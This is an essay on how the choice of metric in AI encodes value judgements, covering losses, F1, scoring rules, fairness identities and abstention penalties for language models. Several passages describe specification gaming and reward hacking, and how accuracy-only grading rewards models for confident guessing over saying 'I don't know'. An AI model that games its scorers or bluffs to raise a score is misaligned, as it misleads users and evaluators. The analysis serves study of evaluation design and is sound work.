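# Specification, solution and evaluation in AI: how the choice of metric encodes values

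## The task, the answer and the score

Research in artificial intelligence (AI) usually breaks a problem into three parts. A specification states the task in words, code, data or a reward. A candidate solution is anything a person or machine offers as an answer, such as a label for a photograph, a program, a proof or a course of action. An evaluator, which can be a suite of software tests, a formula, a person or another AI model, scores the candidates. The metric is the rule that turns the evaluator's observations into a number or a ranking.

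The specification for a sorting program might require it to return the same items in ascending order. The evaluator runs each candidate program on a thousand lists, and the metric is the share of lists that come back in order. A large part of the appeal of such a task is that strangers can compete on it without agreeing on a method. But a program that always returns an empty list gets full marks, because an empty list counts as in order and the people who wrote the test forgot to check that the output contains the same items as the input.

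The split therefore raises two questions. How does the choice of score determine which errors, people and outcomes count? What happens when a system becomes very good at raising a score that only approximates what its makers wanted?

### A problem as a test

The idea that a problem is defined by a test for its solution is as old as AI research. John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who named the field, opened his 1956 paper *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* by calling a problem well-defined "if there is a test which can be applied to a ...". The test must confirm a correct solution in a finite number of steps, but given an incorrect one, it may either reject it or run forever.

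McCarthy then formalised the idea using Turing machines, which are idealised computers. Such a machine can carry out any test, so solving a well-defined problem amounts to finding an input that makes one of these machines produce a wanted output. Let $f_m(n)$ be the output of the $m$-th machine when its input is the number $n$. Given $m$ and a wanted result $r$, the solver has to find an input $g(m,r)$ such that $f_m(g(m,r)) = r$. A simple solver tries all the numbers, running each calculation a few steps at a time so that one that never ends doesn't hold up the rest. It succeeds whenever a solution exists, but it is hopelessly slow, and McCarthy compared it to looking for a proof by checking every possible English essay.

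McCarthy saw that this kind of search has no notion of partial success, and that knowing when it is close helps a searcher a great deal. Modern training methods provide that information through scores that change by small amounts, but those scores often differ from the test that defined the problem. He also conceded that some worthwhile problems have no such test. They may have several more or less satisfactory answers, as hiring does, and no way to decide in reasonable time whether a better one exists.

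In *Commentary on "The inversion ..."*, McCarthy (1982) recalled that the idea had not seemed promising even when he first wrote the paper in 1952. Methods that work backwards from the test use no common sense and no knowledge of the subject. The wording of the test therefore matters a great deal, because anything the designer knows but leaves out of it has no influence on the search.

McCarthy's *Towards a Mathematical Science of Computation* (1996), a reissue of a paper from the early 1960s, equates a problem with the criterion for accepting a solution. He adds that one can understand a problem completely without having any method for solving it. Under this definition, a test is always correct for the problem it defines, though that problem may differ from the one somebody had in mind.

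Researchers often confuse the problem with their method for solving it. John Langford, a machine-learning researcher, describes common examples in a blog post, *Don't mix the solution into the problem*. Some researchers say that learning means finding a good separating hyperplane, a flat boundary between two classes of data points. That is only one method, and people who mistake it for the problem will be surprised when a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions, does well. Others confuse the quantity their algorithm minimises with the one that the real problem requires them to minimise. Langford recommends stating the real problem, marking where the solution begins, and reporting the result in the problem's own terms.

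By 1988 AI researchers were describing their work as a cycle of five stages: refine a topic to a task and a rough idea of how to do it, design a method, build a program, design experiments, then run them and analyse the results. Those results inform the next round. Evaluation is part of every stage. When choosing the task, researchers should ask how they will recognise a solution, and when designing the experiments, they should ask who sets the criteria for good performance. A team that waits until the program runs to ask these questions may have nothing to compare the program with.

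Machine learning later fixed much of this in advance through benchmarks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists four components of a predictive benchmark: a learning problem that says what to predict, a standard dataset with separate parts for training and evaluation, a metric, and a public leaderboard. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, had the authority and the money to make such contests the norm. Researchers who enter one choose their method after someone else has chosen the task, the data and the score.

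### From "good employees" to a number

People use the word "objective" for four things: the intended goal, the written specification, the loss or reward that a system trains on, and the metric its makers use to report its performance. An employer who wants software to find good employees will have to deal with all four.

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) reports on six months spent observing how a corporate data-science team turned business goals into prediction problems. It also gives a hypothetical example, in which an employer wants to hire personable sales staff. That is the intended goal, though much of it is unwritten; presumably the employer also wants people who are honest with customers. Being personable is hard to define and measure, and sales figures are easier to monitor, so the employer defines a good employee as the person with the highest predicted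 sales. The specification becomes "predict each applicant's sales", and sales figures become a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes the place of the goal.

The employer could instead have had managers label CVs by hand for ability at teamwork, an alternative the philosopher Rune Nyrup discusses in *The Limits of Value Transparency in Machine Learning* (2022). Nyrup points out that such judgements are seldom fully reliable and could easily reproduce social biases. The employer has to weigh how faithfully a quantity captures the intended quality against how reliably it can be predicted. The interactive simulator *FairTargetSim* (2024) lets users compare two definitions of the quantity to predict. It builds a model for each and shows how the two differ in fairness and overall performance.

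The task must be translated again for a learning algorithm, which adjusts the numbers inside the model during training to lower a loss or raise a reward. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) treats these two terms as roughly equivalent apart from their direction. A common loss for sales figures is the squared difference between predicted and actual sales, averaged over past employees. Suppose that model A misses everybody's sales by 20,000 dollars, while model B is exactly right about nine people in ten and misses the tenth by 100,000. In thousands of dollars, A has a mean squared error of 400 and B has one of 1,000, so A does better. Under the mean absolute difference, A scores 20 and B scores 10, so B does better. The instruction to predict sales doesn't determine which loss is right, but the choice matters a good deal to the person whose sales B gets wrong.

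The managers who buy the software will probably see only a metric, never the loss. The metric might be the share of the model's fifty top-ranked people who ended up in the best quarter of the sales force. It doesn't depend on how the model ordered everyone below the top fifty, so two models that treat those people very differently can get the same score.

Loss and metric can also rank classifiers in opposite orders. In Langford's example of a clean report, the problem is to minimise the error rate. The method trains a classifier on squared loss, because that loss is an upper bound on the error rate and a computer can minimise it, and the result is an error rate of 0.34. An upper bound does not guarantee that the classifier with the lower loss makes fewer errors. Suppose the correct label is always 1 and any output above zero counts as correct. A classifier that always outputs 3 then makes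 no mistakes but has a squared loss of 4, while one that always outputs −0.1 is wrong every time but has a loss of 1.21.

None of these numbers will reveal a fault in the specification. Suppose managers have been giving women the poorer sales territories. A model trained on the resulting sales figures will tend to rank women lower, and it will look accurate when tested on figures from the same territories. Passi and Barocas explain the mechanism with arrests, which often stand in for crime in policing software although they are a racially biased record of it. If the same process labels the training data and the test data, the metric measures how well the model predicts the label and can't show when the model is wrong about the world.

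Rudner and Toner describe a real case of this kind. Amazon built a tool that rated applicants' résumés from one to five stars, and trained it on the résumés of people it had already hired. The goal was to rate strong candidates highly, but the design favoured candidates who resembled earlier hires. After several months, engineers found that the model marked down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". It is unclear how much Amazon used the tool in practice. Rudner and Toner distinguish between the ideal specification (what the designer really wants), the design specification (what is built into the system) and the revealed specification (what the system actually does). Their design specification covers both the written task and the loss, which are separate in the hiring example because either can go wrong without the other.

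### When one score does every job

In the hiring example, the loss, the metric and the employer's later experience with the staff are separate measures, so a disagreement among them can alert someone to a problem. AI researchers have never fully separated training from testing. Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues observe in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* that tasks are used both to train systems and to evaluate them. Two current methods bring training and testing even closer together.

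Reinforcement learning trains a model by reward, and the reward can come from automatically checked answers. A language model writes many answers to a mathematics or programming problem. A checker compares each final answer with a key, or runs the code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. Training then makes answers like those that earned a 1 more likely. If a checker is also available when the model is in use, developers can have the model write a hundred answers and keep one that passes. The published result is also the share of answers that pass. The problems in the published test are usually new, but the rule for calling an answer correct is often the same as in training.

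The other is program search, in which a model proposes changes to a program, an evaluator scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for the next round. The team then reports the highest score as its finding. This method is McCarthy's enumeration with better guesses and a measure of how close each guess is to a solution, which he found missing.

In both methods, a flaw in the score affects every stage, and there is no second measurement to reveal it. Suppose a checker wrongly passes one bad program in a thousand. That is excellent for a person who submits a single program, but a search through 10,000 bad programs will turn up about ten that pass. If none of the candidates is good, every program the search returns is bad. Training on those programs would then produce more bad programs that pass.

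*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, argues that more capable systems make this problem worse. Even when a specification is only slightly off, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one. A poorer algorithm would have missed that solution and ended up closer to what the designer wanted. This is an argument rather than a measured result, and it depends on whether designers get better at writing specifications as quickly as algorithms get better at exploiting them.

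### Gaming, Goodhart's law and values

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of the roughly 60 examples they had collected, a simulated robot was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block over instead of stacking it. When the score a system exploits is its training reward, many people call this reward hacking, though usage is loose.

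For someone who only wants to know whether a learning algorithm works, the flipped block is a good sign, because the algorithm found a new way to get a high score. The behaviour counts as gaming only when judged against a goal that the specification left out. Krakovna and colleagues say that surprising good solutions and surprising bad ones lie on a spectrum, and that they know of no objective way to tell them apart. To decide whether a high score came from gaming, someone who knows what the task was for therefore has to look at the solution.

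Goodhart's law is older and concerns measures in general. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, sales figures may track good work fairly well until hiring and bonuses depend on them. Staff then have a reason to push products that customers will later return, and the figures track good work less well. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) lists the same worry among the criticisms of benchmarks: over time, researchers who compete on a fixed test may build models that exploit accidents in its data. How far a measure degrades should depend on the optimisation pressure, meaning how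 hard people or machines search for a higher score.

People use "value-laden" in several ways. For Nyrup, a decision is value-laden when it is contingent and the reasonable options differ in their potential impacts on things that people care about. A decision is contingent if someone with the same evidence and resources could reasonably have chosen differently. The philosopher Zina Ward, in *On "Value-Laden" Science* (2021), distinguishes four senses, in which values motivate a choice, justify it, cause it or are affected by it. A choice can be value-laden in one sense and not another, so two people who seem to disagree may both be right, as she adds in *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*.

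Nyrup uses "value-laden" in the sense that concerns impact. In this sense, the employer who picks sales figures because they were already in the database has made a value-laden choice, even if nobody thought about values. Nyrup remarks that few philosophers would deny that many scientific decisions are value-laden in this way, though what to do about it is contested.

The first of two separate claims about metrics is that every metric embodies a value judgement. To establish this for a given metric under Nyrup's definition, someone has to produce a reasonable alternative and show that the two would treat people or outcomes differently. A metric with no reasonable alternative would be a counterexample. The most promising candidate seems to be a program that checks formal proofs line by line, although someone still has to decide which theorems deserve proof.

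The second claim is that optimising a metric tends to defeat its purpose. Evidence for this must include a measure of the goal that is independent of the metric, and must show that measure stalling or falling while the metric rises. Single examples cannot establish a tendency, because that requires knowing how often this happens and how strongly the metric was being optimised.

Neither claim implies the other. The choice of sales figures would be value-laden even if the employer computed them once and never acted on them. The block-stacking robot's reward failed even though everybody agrees about what the robot should have done. But the claims overlap in one case, which Nyrup notices. A system that exploits a loose specification may end up following one of several plausible readings of the goal, leaving its makers with a priority that none of them chose.

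## Arguments and proofs about what a metric commits its user to

A few lines of algebra show that the choice among metrics that count errors is value-laden. The underlying argument comes from a 1950s dispute among philosophers of science about whether scientists can do their work without making moral judgements.

### How sure is sure enough

Philosophers call the risk of drawing a false conclusion from evidence "inductive risk". Richard Rudner built an argument on it in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). The usual arguments that science involves values were that scientists choose which problems to study, and that they are human and have biases. Opponents replied that choosing a problem comes before the science starts, and that a good scientist tries to get rid of bias. Rudner thought the usual arguments were too weak to survive such replies, so he looked for a value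 judgement inside the scientific method itself.

Rudner argued that scientists make a value judgment when they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We need to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Statisticians make the same decision when they choose a significance level, which fixes how often they are willing to reject a true hypothesis. Rudner quoted a textbook that listed the three levels in common use and said there was "nothing sacred" about them.

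He stated that he was analysing what accepting a hypothesis involves. Whether scientists consciously weigh the consequences is a question for psychology and sociology. In Ward's terms, values are needed to justify the choice, whether or not they motivated it.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. How much evidence is needed to accept that the whole batch is safe depends on whether a physician will give the vaccine to a child or a veterinarian will give it to a pet monkey, and the hypothesis doesn't mention either. Applying the strictest standard to everyone gives the wrong answer for every less demanding use. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist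 report a single probability that the batch is safe and let the physician and the veterinarian each decide whether to use it.

Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 0.9 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, which requires another decision about how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any other hypotheses, but he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view. He also admitted that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how much a body of evidence supports a hypothesis, and that physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations without attaching a probability to them. He wrote that these problems might be fatal to his own account but could not make Rudner's correct.

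Heather Douglas later took up Rudner's side, arguing in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that values enter long before anyone accepts or rejects a final hypothesis. Her main example is a 1978 study in which researchers tested dioxin on rats for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. Calling doubtful slides healthy makes dioxin look safer and encourages weak regulation, while calling them cancerous encourages regulation that may be needlessly strict. An industry-sponsored re-evaluation in 1990 found fewer cancers and helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

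Douglas also repeats Rudner's point that estimating uncertainty itself requires value judgements. She writes that, to her knowledge, Rudner's critics never addressed this point, but Jeffrey did, on the last page of his article. Her example of the rat livers is a harder problem for Jeffrey. He assumed that the scientist already has some evidence and can work out a probability from it, but in the dioxin study the pathologists' judgements produced the evidence.

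Douglas thinks that values may determine how much evidence to demand but may not replace it, so wanting dioxin to be harmless is no reason to believe that it is. She also accepts that values matter little when there is hardly any uncertainty, or when nobody could foresee the consequences of an error.

The philosopher Gregor Betz defends the ideal of value-free science with a more elaborate version of Jeffrey's reply. As Nyrup describes it, Betz wants scientists to assert only what is beyond reasonable doubt and to hedge everything else so that the uncertainty is explicit. When two methods are reasonable, they should try both and report the results. In the dioxin study, this would mean publishing one cancer rate with the doubtful slides counted as tumours and another with them counted as healthy. This seems to work for one such choice, but a study with ten independent choices of this kind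 has 1,024 possible versions, and Nyrup objects that scientists can analyse and communicate only a small fraction of them. He adds that laypeople may not understand the technical language of uncertainty, and that scientists can't always put what they know into words. Betz presents his proposal as an ideal, which leaves open what to do when scientists fall short of it.

In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for a narrower group, scientists who advise policy makers. Her reasons are practical and concern the form in which advisers have to communicate their results. This seems to me the right place to look. Jeffrey showed that a scientist who doesn't know how people will use a result can't choose one standard of proof that suits every use. But many people have to answer yes or no,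 and so do most of the classifiers that AI researchers build.

### The price of a miss

Jeffrey's article also contains the rule needed to make Rudner's argument exact. Under this rule, which he calls the Bayes criterion, a rational person chooses the action with the greatest expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In his example of skating on a frozen lake, if the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, one should skate.

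Now let $p$ be the probability that a patient is ill. Treating a healthy patient is a false alarm, or false positive, and costs $C_{FP}$. Failing to treat an ill one is a miss, or false negative, and costs $C_{FN}$. Correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of treating is then $(1-p)C_{FP}$, and that of not treating is $pC_{FN}$. Treatment is better when

$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}.$$

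If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1, and a doctor should treat some patients who are probably healthy. The threshold depends only on how bad the two errors are relative to each other, so users of the formula don't have to put a price on a life, but they do have to say how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss.

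Most metrics imply an answer to that question, even when their users have never thought about it. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two screening tests for a disease and tries both on the same 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill. Test A finds 60 of the ill patients and raises 20 false alarms. Test B finds 90 and raises 80.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 60 | 90 |
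| Ill patients missed | 40 | 10 |
| False alarms | 20 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 91% |
| F1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Total cost if a miss costs the same as a false alarm | 60 | 90 |
| Total cost if a miss costs twice as much | 100 | 100 |
| Total cost if a miss costs ten times as much | 420 | 180 |

Accuracy is the share of patients whom the test classifies correctly. A scores higher than B because accuracy counts all errors equally, and A makes 60 errors to B's 90. A hospital that chooses by accuracy therefore treats missing a sick patient as no worse than alarming a healthy one. Few doctors would agree with that. A test that declared everybody healthy would have an accuracy of 90%, only one point below B's.

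F1 is a common alternative for rare conditions. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of ill patients whom the test finds. Test A has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.6, while test B has a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.9. Both have an F1 of 0.667.

The total costs are also equal when a miss costs exactly twice as much as a false alarm, and B is better once it costs more than that. This is no coincidence. Written in terms of errors, with $P$ ill patients in all,

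$$F_1 = \frac{2(P-FN)}{2P-FN+FP}.$$

Rearranging the definition of F1 shows that all tests with the same score $F$ satisfy $F\cdot FP + (2-F)\cdot FN = 2P(1-F)$. One miss therefore counts as much as $(2-F)/F$ false alarms, which is 3 at a score of 0.5, 2 at 0.667 and about 1.2 at 0.9. A team that uses F1 is committed to caring less about misses, relative to false alarms, as its tests improve. I can't think of a disease for which that would be the right policy, although F1 may still rank tests fairly well when nobody knows how much harm each kind of error does.

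The right choice also depends on how common the disease is, even if the hospital's values and the tests stay the same. Suppose the hospital tests 1,000 people of whom only 10 are ill. If the tests catch the same share of the ill and falsely flag the same share of the healthy as before, A will miss 4 people and raise 22 false alarms, while B will miss 1 and raise 88. B finds three more ill people but raises 66 more false alarms, so it is now the better choice only if a miss is more than 22 times as bad as a false alarm.

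This is the clearest support so far for the claim that metrics embody value judgements. The two tests are reasonable alternatives, thirty ill patients get treatment under one and not the other, and no fact about the tests settles which is better. But the values in a metric affect the decision only when the candidates trade one kind of error for another. If a third test found 95 of the ill patients with 10 false alarms, it would beat both A and B on accuracy, on F1 and under any positive weights for missed cases and false alarms. People who disagree about those weights could still agree that the third test is best.

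### Reporting probabilities instead

Many classifiers can already do what Jeffrey wanted from scientists. They output a probability for each patient, and a hospital can apply a threshold of 0.1 for one treatment and 0.5 for another. The classifier's developers don't need to know how harmful each kind of error would be.

However, they do have to score the probabilities, both to train the model and to choose among models. They normally use a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that proper scoring rules are mixtures of threshold scores, so they carry a view about false alarms and misses even though they appear not to. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) applies this result to language models. Schervish's result is easy to check for the two most popular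 rules.

Take somebody whose costs add up to 1, with a false alarm costing $c$ and a miss costing $1-c$. By the formula above, this person acts when the reported probability $q$ exceeds $c$. If the patient is ill, they lose $1-c$ whenever $c$ is at least $q$. If the patient is healthy, they lose $c$ whenever $c$ is below $q$. Now imagine a crowd of such people with different thresholds, give the threshold $c$ a weight $w(c)$, and add up the losses:

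$$L(q,\text{ill}) = \int_q^1 (1-c)\,w(c)\,dc, \qquad L(q,\text{healthy}) = \int_0^q c\,w(c)\,dc.$$

With the constant weight $w(c)=2$, the losses are $(1-q)^2$ and $q^2$, the squared error that forecasters call the Brier score. With $w(c)=1/(c(1-c))$, they are $-\ln q$ and $-\ln(1-q)$, the logarithmic loss that developers use to train most classifiers. The Brier score weights every threshold equally, while the logarithmic loss gives a threshold of 0.01 about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 0.5. Training on logarithmic loss therefore puts most of the emphasis on decisions where one kind of error is far worse than the other.

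The difference can change which model scores better. Suppose that one patient in a hundred is ill. Model X gives every patient a probability of one in a million, and model Y gives every patient one in ten. Over a hundred patients, X has the better Brier score, with a total loss of 1.0 against 1.8, and Y has the better logarithmic loss, with 12.7 against 13.8. Y is more useful to anyone whose threshold is below 0.01, since they would rather treat all hundred patients than miss the ill one. For thresholds between 0.01 and 0.1, X is more useful, because Y causes 99 false alarms, which outweigh the benefit of finding the one ill patient. Above 0.1, nobody acts on either model. The logarithmic loss favours Y because it gives more weight to very low thresholds.

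Still, Jeffrey's reply is stronger than Rudner might have expected. A third model that gives every patient the correct figure of 1% beats X and Y under both rules, and would under any proper scoring rule that gives some weight to every threshold. The weighting matters only for models that get probabilities wrong, because it determines which mistakes the developers tolerate. All real models get some probabilities wrong, so developers still have to make a value judgement, but it is smaller and more technical than choosing a single threshold for everybody.

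Rudner's regress also looks different for a machine. A classifier outputs 0.9 without accepting any hypothesis about its own reliability, so in this respect it is like the scientist Jeffrey described. But the hospital has to accept such a hypothesis before it can rely on the number, and how closely it checks should depend on what happens if the number is wrong.

Douglas's objection applies to classifiers almost unchanged. If pathologists label doubtful slides as healthy, a model trained on those labels will learn the probability that a pathologist with this habit would call a slide cancerous. Even if the model estimates that probability perfectly, its output will still reflect the pathologists' judgement about which error is worse. As with the biased sales figures, scoring the model against the same labels can't reveal that judgement.

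### Guessing and "I don't know"

A language model that answers questions can err by giving a wrong answer or by declining to answer a question it would have got right. Most benchmarks score a refusal to answer the same as a wrong answer.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at OpenAI, use this to explain why models often state plausible falsehoods with confidence, which AI researchers call hallucination. They asked a leading open model for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

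Their proof about grading shows that abstaining is never the best response when a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. If a model assigns probability $p$ to an answer being right, guessing that answer has an expected score of $p$, while abstaining scores 0. The proof assumes that one of finitely many possible answers is correct, so at least one of them must have a probability above 0. A model with no information about anybody's birthday could guess a random date 365 times and expect to gain one point. It would also give about 364 false answers, which wouldn't lower its score.

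The proof applies to any system graded in this way, including one that can search the web. It shows what the grading rewards, but not whether a given model hallucinates for this reason. Kalai and colleagues explain the origin of the errors differently. Training a model to imitate text will produce falsehoods about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, even if the text contains no errors. They use the argument about grading to explain why later training hasn't removed these falsehoods.

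Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and take away $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score of an answer is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. This is the screening formula again. A wrong answer is the false alarm, with a cost of $t/(1-t)$, and withholding a right answer is the miss, with a cost of 1. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the middle case, which is a slip.) Ordinary right-or-wrong grading is the case where $t$ is 0. Someone who ranks models by accuracy has thus decided that a wrong answer does no more harm than no answer.

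Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks, eight from two popular leaderboards and two influential tests with their own leaderboards. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams, SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair real software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from dozens of fields. The tenth, WildBench, has another AI model rate answers to real users' questions from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 5 or 6 to a fair answer with factual errors or hallucinations and 3 or 4 to an answer that doesn't help the user, so an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a partly invented reply.

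Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and the team picked them for their prominence. That suits an argument about the scores developers care most about, but the sample can't show how common the pattern is among benchmarks in general. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports the same pattern in MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, four other widely used benchmarks. It also points out that the problem gets worse when a benchmark doubles as training data, because the model then receives the score directly as a reward.

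Some tests from 2026 do penalise wrong answers, but the size of the penalty varies considerably. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compares ways of scoring multiple-choice questions. One is the negative marking used in school exams, which deducts $1/(N-1)$ points for a wrong answer to a question with $N$ options. With four options the penalty is a third of a point, and the formula gives a threshold of one in four. A blind guess then gains nothing on average, but the marking encourages very little caution, because a model that can rule out even one option should still guess among the rest.

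*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives the model a short factual question and a threshold as high as 0.85. At that level, a right answer earns 0.15 points, a wrong one loses 0.85 and abstaining earns nothing, so a model needs nearly six right answers to make up for one mistake. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removes the correct option from multiple-choice questions, so the model can avoid losing points only by abstaining. To separate ignorance from a reluctance to abstain, it also examines the subset of questions that the model had consistently answered correctly before the option was removed.

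None of these penalties is neutral. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the right penalty depends on the situation. Making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the capacity limit of a lift. They propose trying several penalties and always telling the model which one applies. This addresses Jeffrey's complaint about the vaccine, because it is like telling the scientist each time whether the patient is a child or a monkey. One model can then be best at every threshold, whereas if the penalty is unstated, the ranking of a cautious model and a bold one depends on which penalty the grader had in mind.

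The 2026 paper also shows that these choices change how real models compare. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than its GPT-5-mini. However, o4-mini answers nearly every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors. When the team stated a penalty for wrong answers in the questions, GPT-5-mini scored higher.

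In a second experiment they tested a simple way of reducing hallucination on four leading models of the time, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Each model answered a question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced their accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With the penalty stated, the same method improved the scores of all four at every penalty. (When the penalty was zero, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

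Stating a penalty for wrong answers doesn't ensure that a model abstains often enough. The four models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but without the consistency check, all of them scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had never answered.

Moon tested how smaller models respond to the threshold, using twelve versions of four open models on short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with either an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention further, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. In another test, Moon told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers, and the threshold still made almost no difference.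 This is one researcher's preprint, and its main results concern models far smaller than the leading ones, but it shows that a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model has understood the penalties it was given. The algebra shows which behaviour earns the most points, but a model may behave very differently.

### When two groups differ

So far, the weight given to an error has not depended on whom it affects. In the screening example, a false alarm counted the same whoever received it. People also often object to a metric because one group gets more of the errors than another.

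The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, compared its predictions with what defendants went on to do. They found that among people who were not charged with a new crime, the tool had labelled Black defendants high-risk much more often than white ones, and they concluded that it was biased. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high-risk label meant much the same thing for both groups, since similar shares of the Black and white defendants who received it went on to reoffend.

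Each side used a reasonable standard of fairness and was broadly right by that standard. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed soon afterwards why this could happen, using an identity that connects four quantities for any group of people. The base rate $p$ is the share who reoffend. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of those who don't reoffend whom the tool flags, and was ProPublica's concern. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who do reoffend. This is the measure Northpointe defended, and it was called precision in the screening example.

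The derivation only requires counting. In a group of $N$ people, $pN$ reoffend, and the tool correctly flags $(1-FNR)\,pN$ of them. If these make up a share PPV of everybody it flags, then for each correct flag there are $(1-PPV)/PPV$ mistaken ones. Multiplying gives the number of people flagged by mistake, and dividing by the $(1-p)N$ people who don't reoffend gives

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\times(1-FNR).$$

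If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, the right-hand side differs between them, so their false positive rates must differ too. The only exceptions are a tool whose flags are always correct and one that flags no reoffenders.

Suppose a tool that predicts reoffending has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 300 people. In the first group, 150 people reoffend and the tool flags 105 of them. Since 60% of flags are correct, it must flag 175 people in total, so it wrongly flags 70 of the 150 who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 0.47. In the second group, 90 people reoffend. The tool flags 63 of them and 105 people in total, so it wrongly flags 42 of the 210 who don't reoffend, a rate of 0.20. Someone who doesn't reoffend is therefore more than twice as likely to be labelled high-risk in the first group as in the second, even if nobody intended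 this or made an arithmetical mistake.

One could insist on equal false positive rates, but then either PPV or FNR must differ between the groups. Suppose the tool flags more people in the second group until its false positive rate is also 0.47, while FNR stays at 0.3. It will then flag 98 people by mistake along with the 63 reoffenders, so a high-risk label will be correct 39% of the time in that group, compared with 60% in the first. Or suppose the tool flags fewer people in the first group until the false positive rate there falls to 0.20, while PPV stays at 0.6. It can then flag only 45 of that group's 150 reoffenders, so it will miss 70% of them, compared with 30% in the second group.

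This result is stronger than the one about screening tests, where a hospital that knew how much harm each kind of error did could pick the better test. Here, people who agree about the harm of each error may still disagree about how to distribute the errors. If they minimise total harm using accurate probabilities, they will apply the same threshold to everyone, and groups with different base rates will generally have different false positive rates. Equalising those rates usually means accepting more total harm or applying different standards to different groups. The harms also fall on different people. A false alarm may keep a defendant in jail, while a miss harms the next victim, so somebody also has to decide how to combine the preferences of people who stand to lose in different ways.

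The proof doesn't establish which standard is right or justify every gap between groups. With a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in both groups, it accounts for false positive rates of 0.47 and 0.20. If a tool's gap is larger, its PPV or FNR must differ between the groups. A more accurate tool can also narrow the gap. If PPV were 0.9 in both groups and FNR stayed at 0.3, the false positive rates would be 0.08 and 0.03.

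The identity also takes the base rates as given, but arrest records may misstate them. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same behaviour, that group's measured base rate will be too high, and some flags counted as correct will be wrong. Nyrup notes that detecting this requires independent data. A court could therefore meet its preferred standard on the recorded figures without meeting it for the people those figures describe.

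## Proofs about optimising a substitute for the real goal

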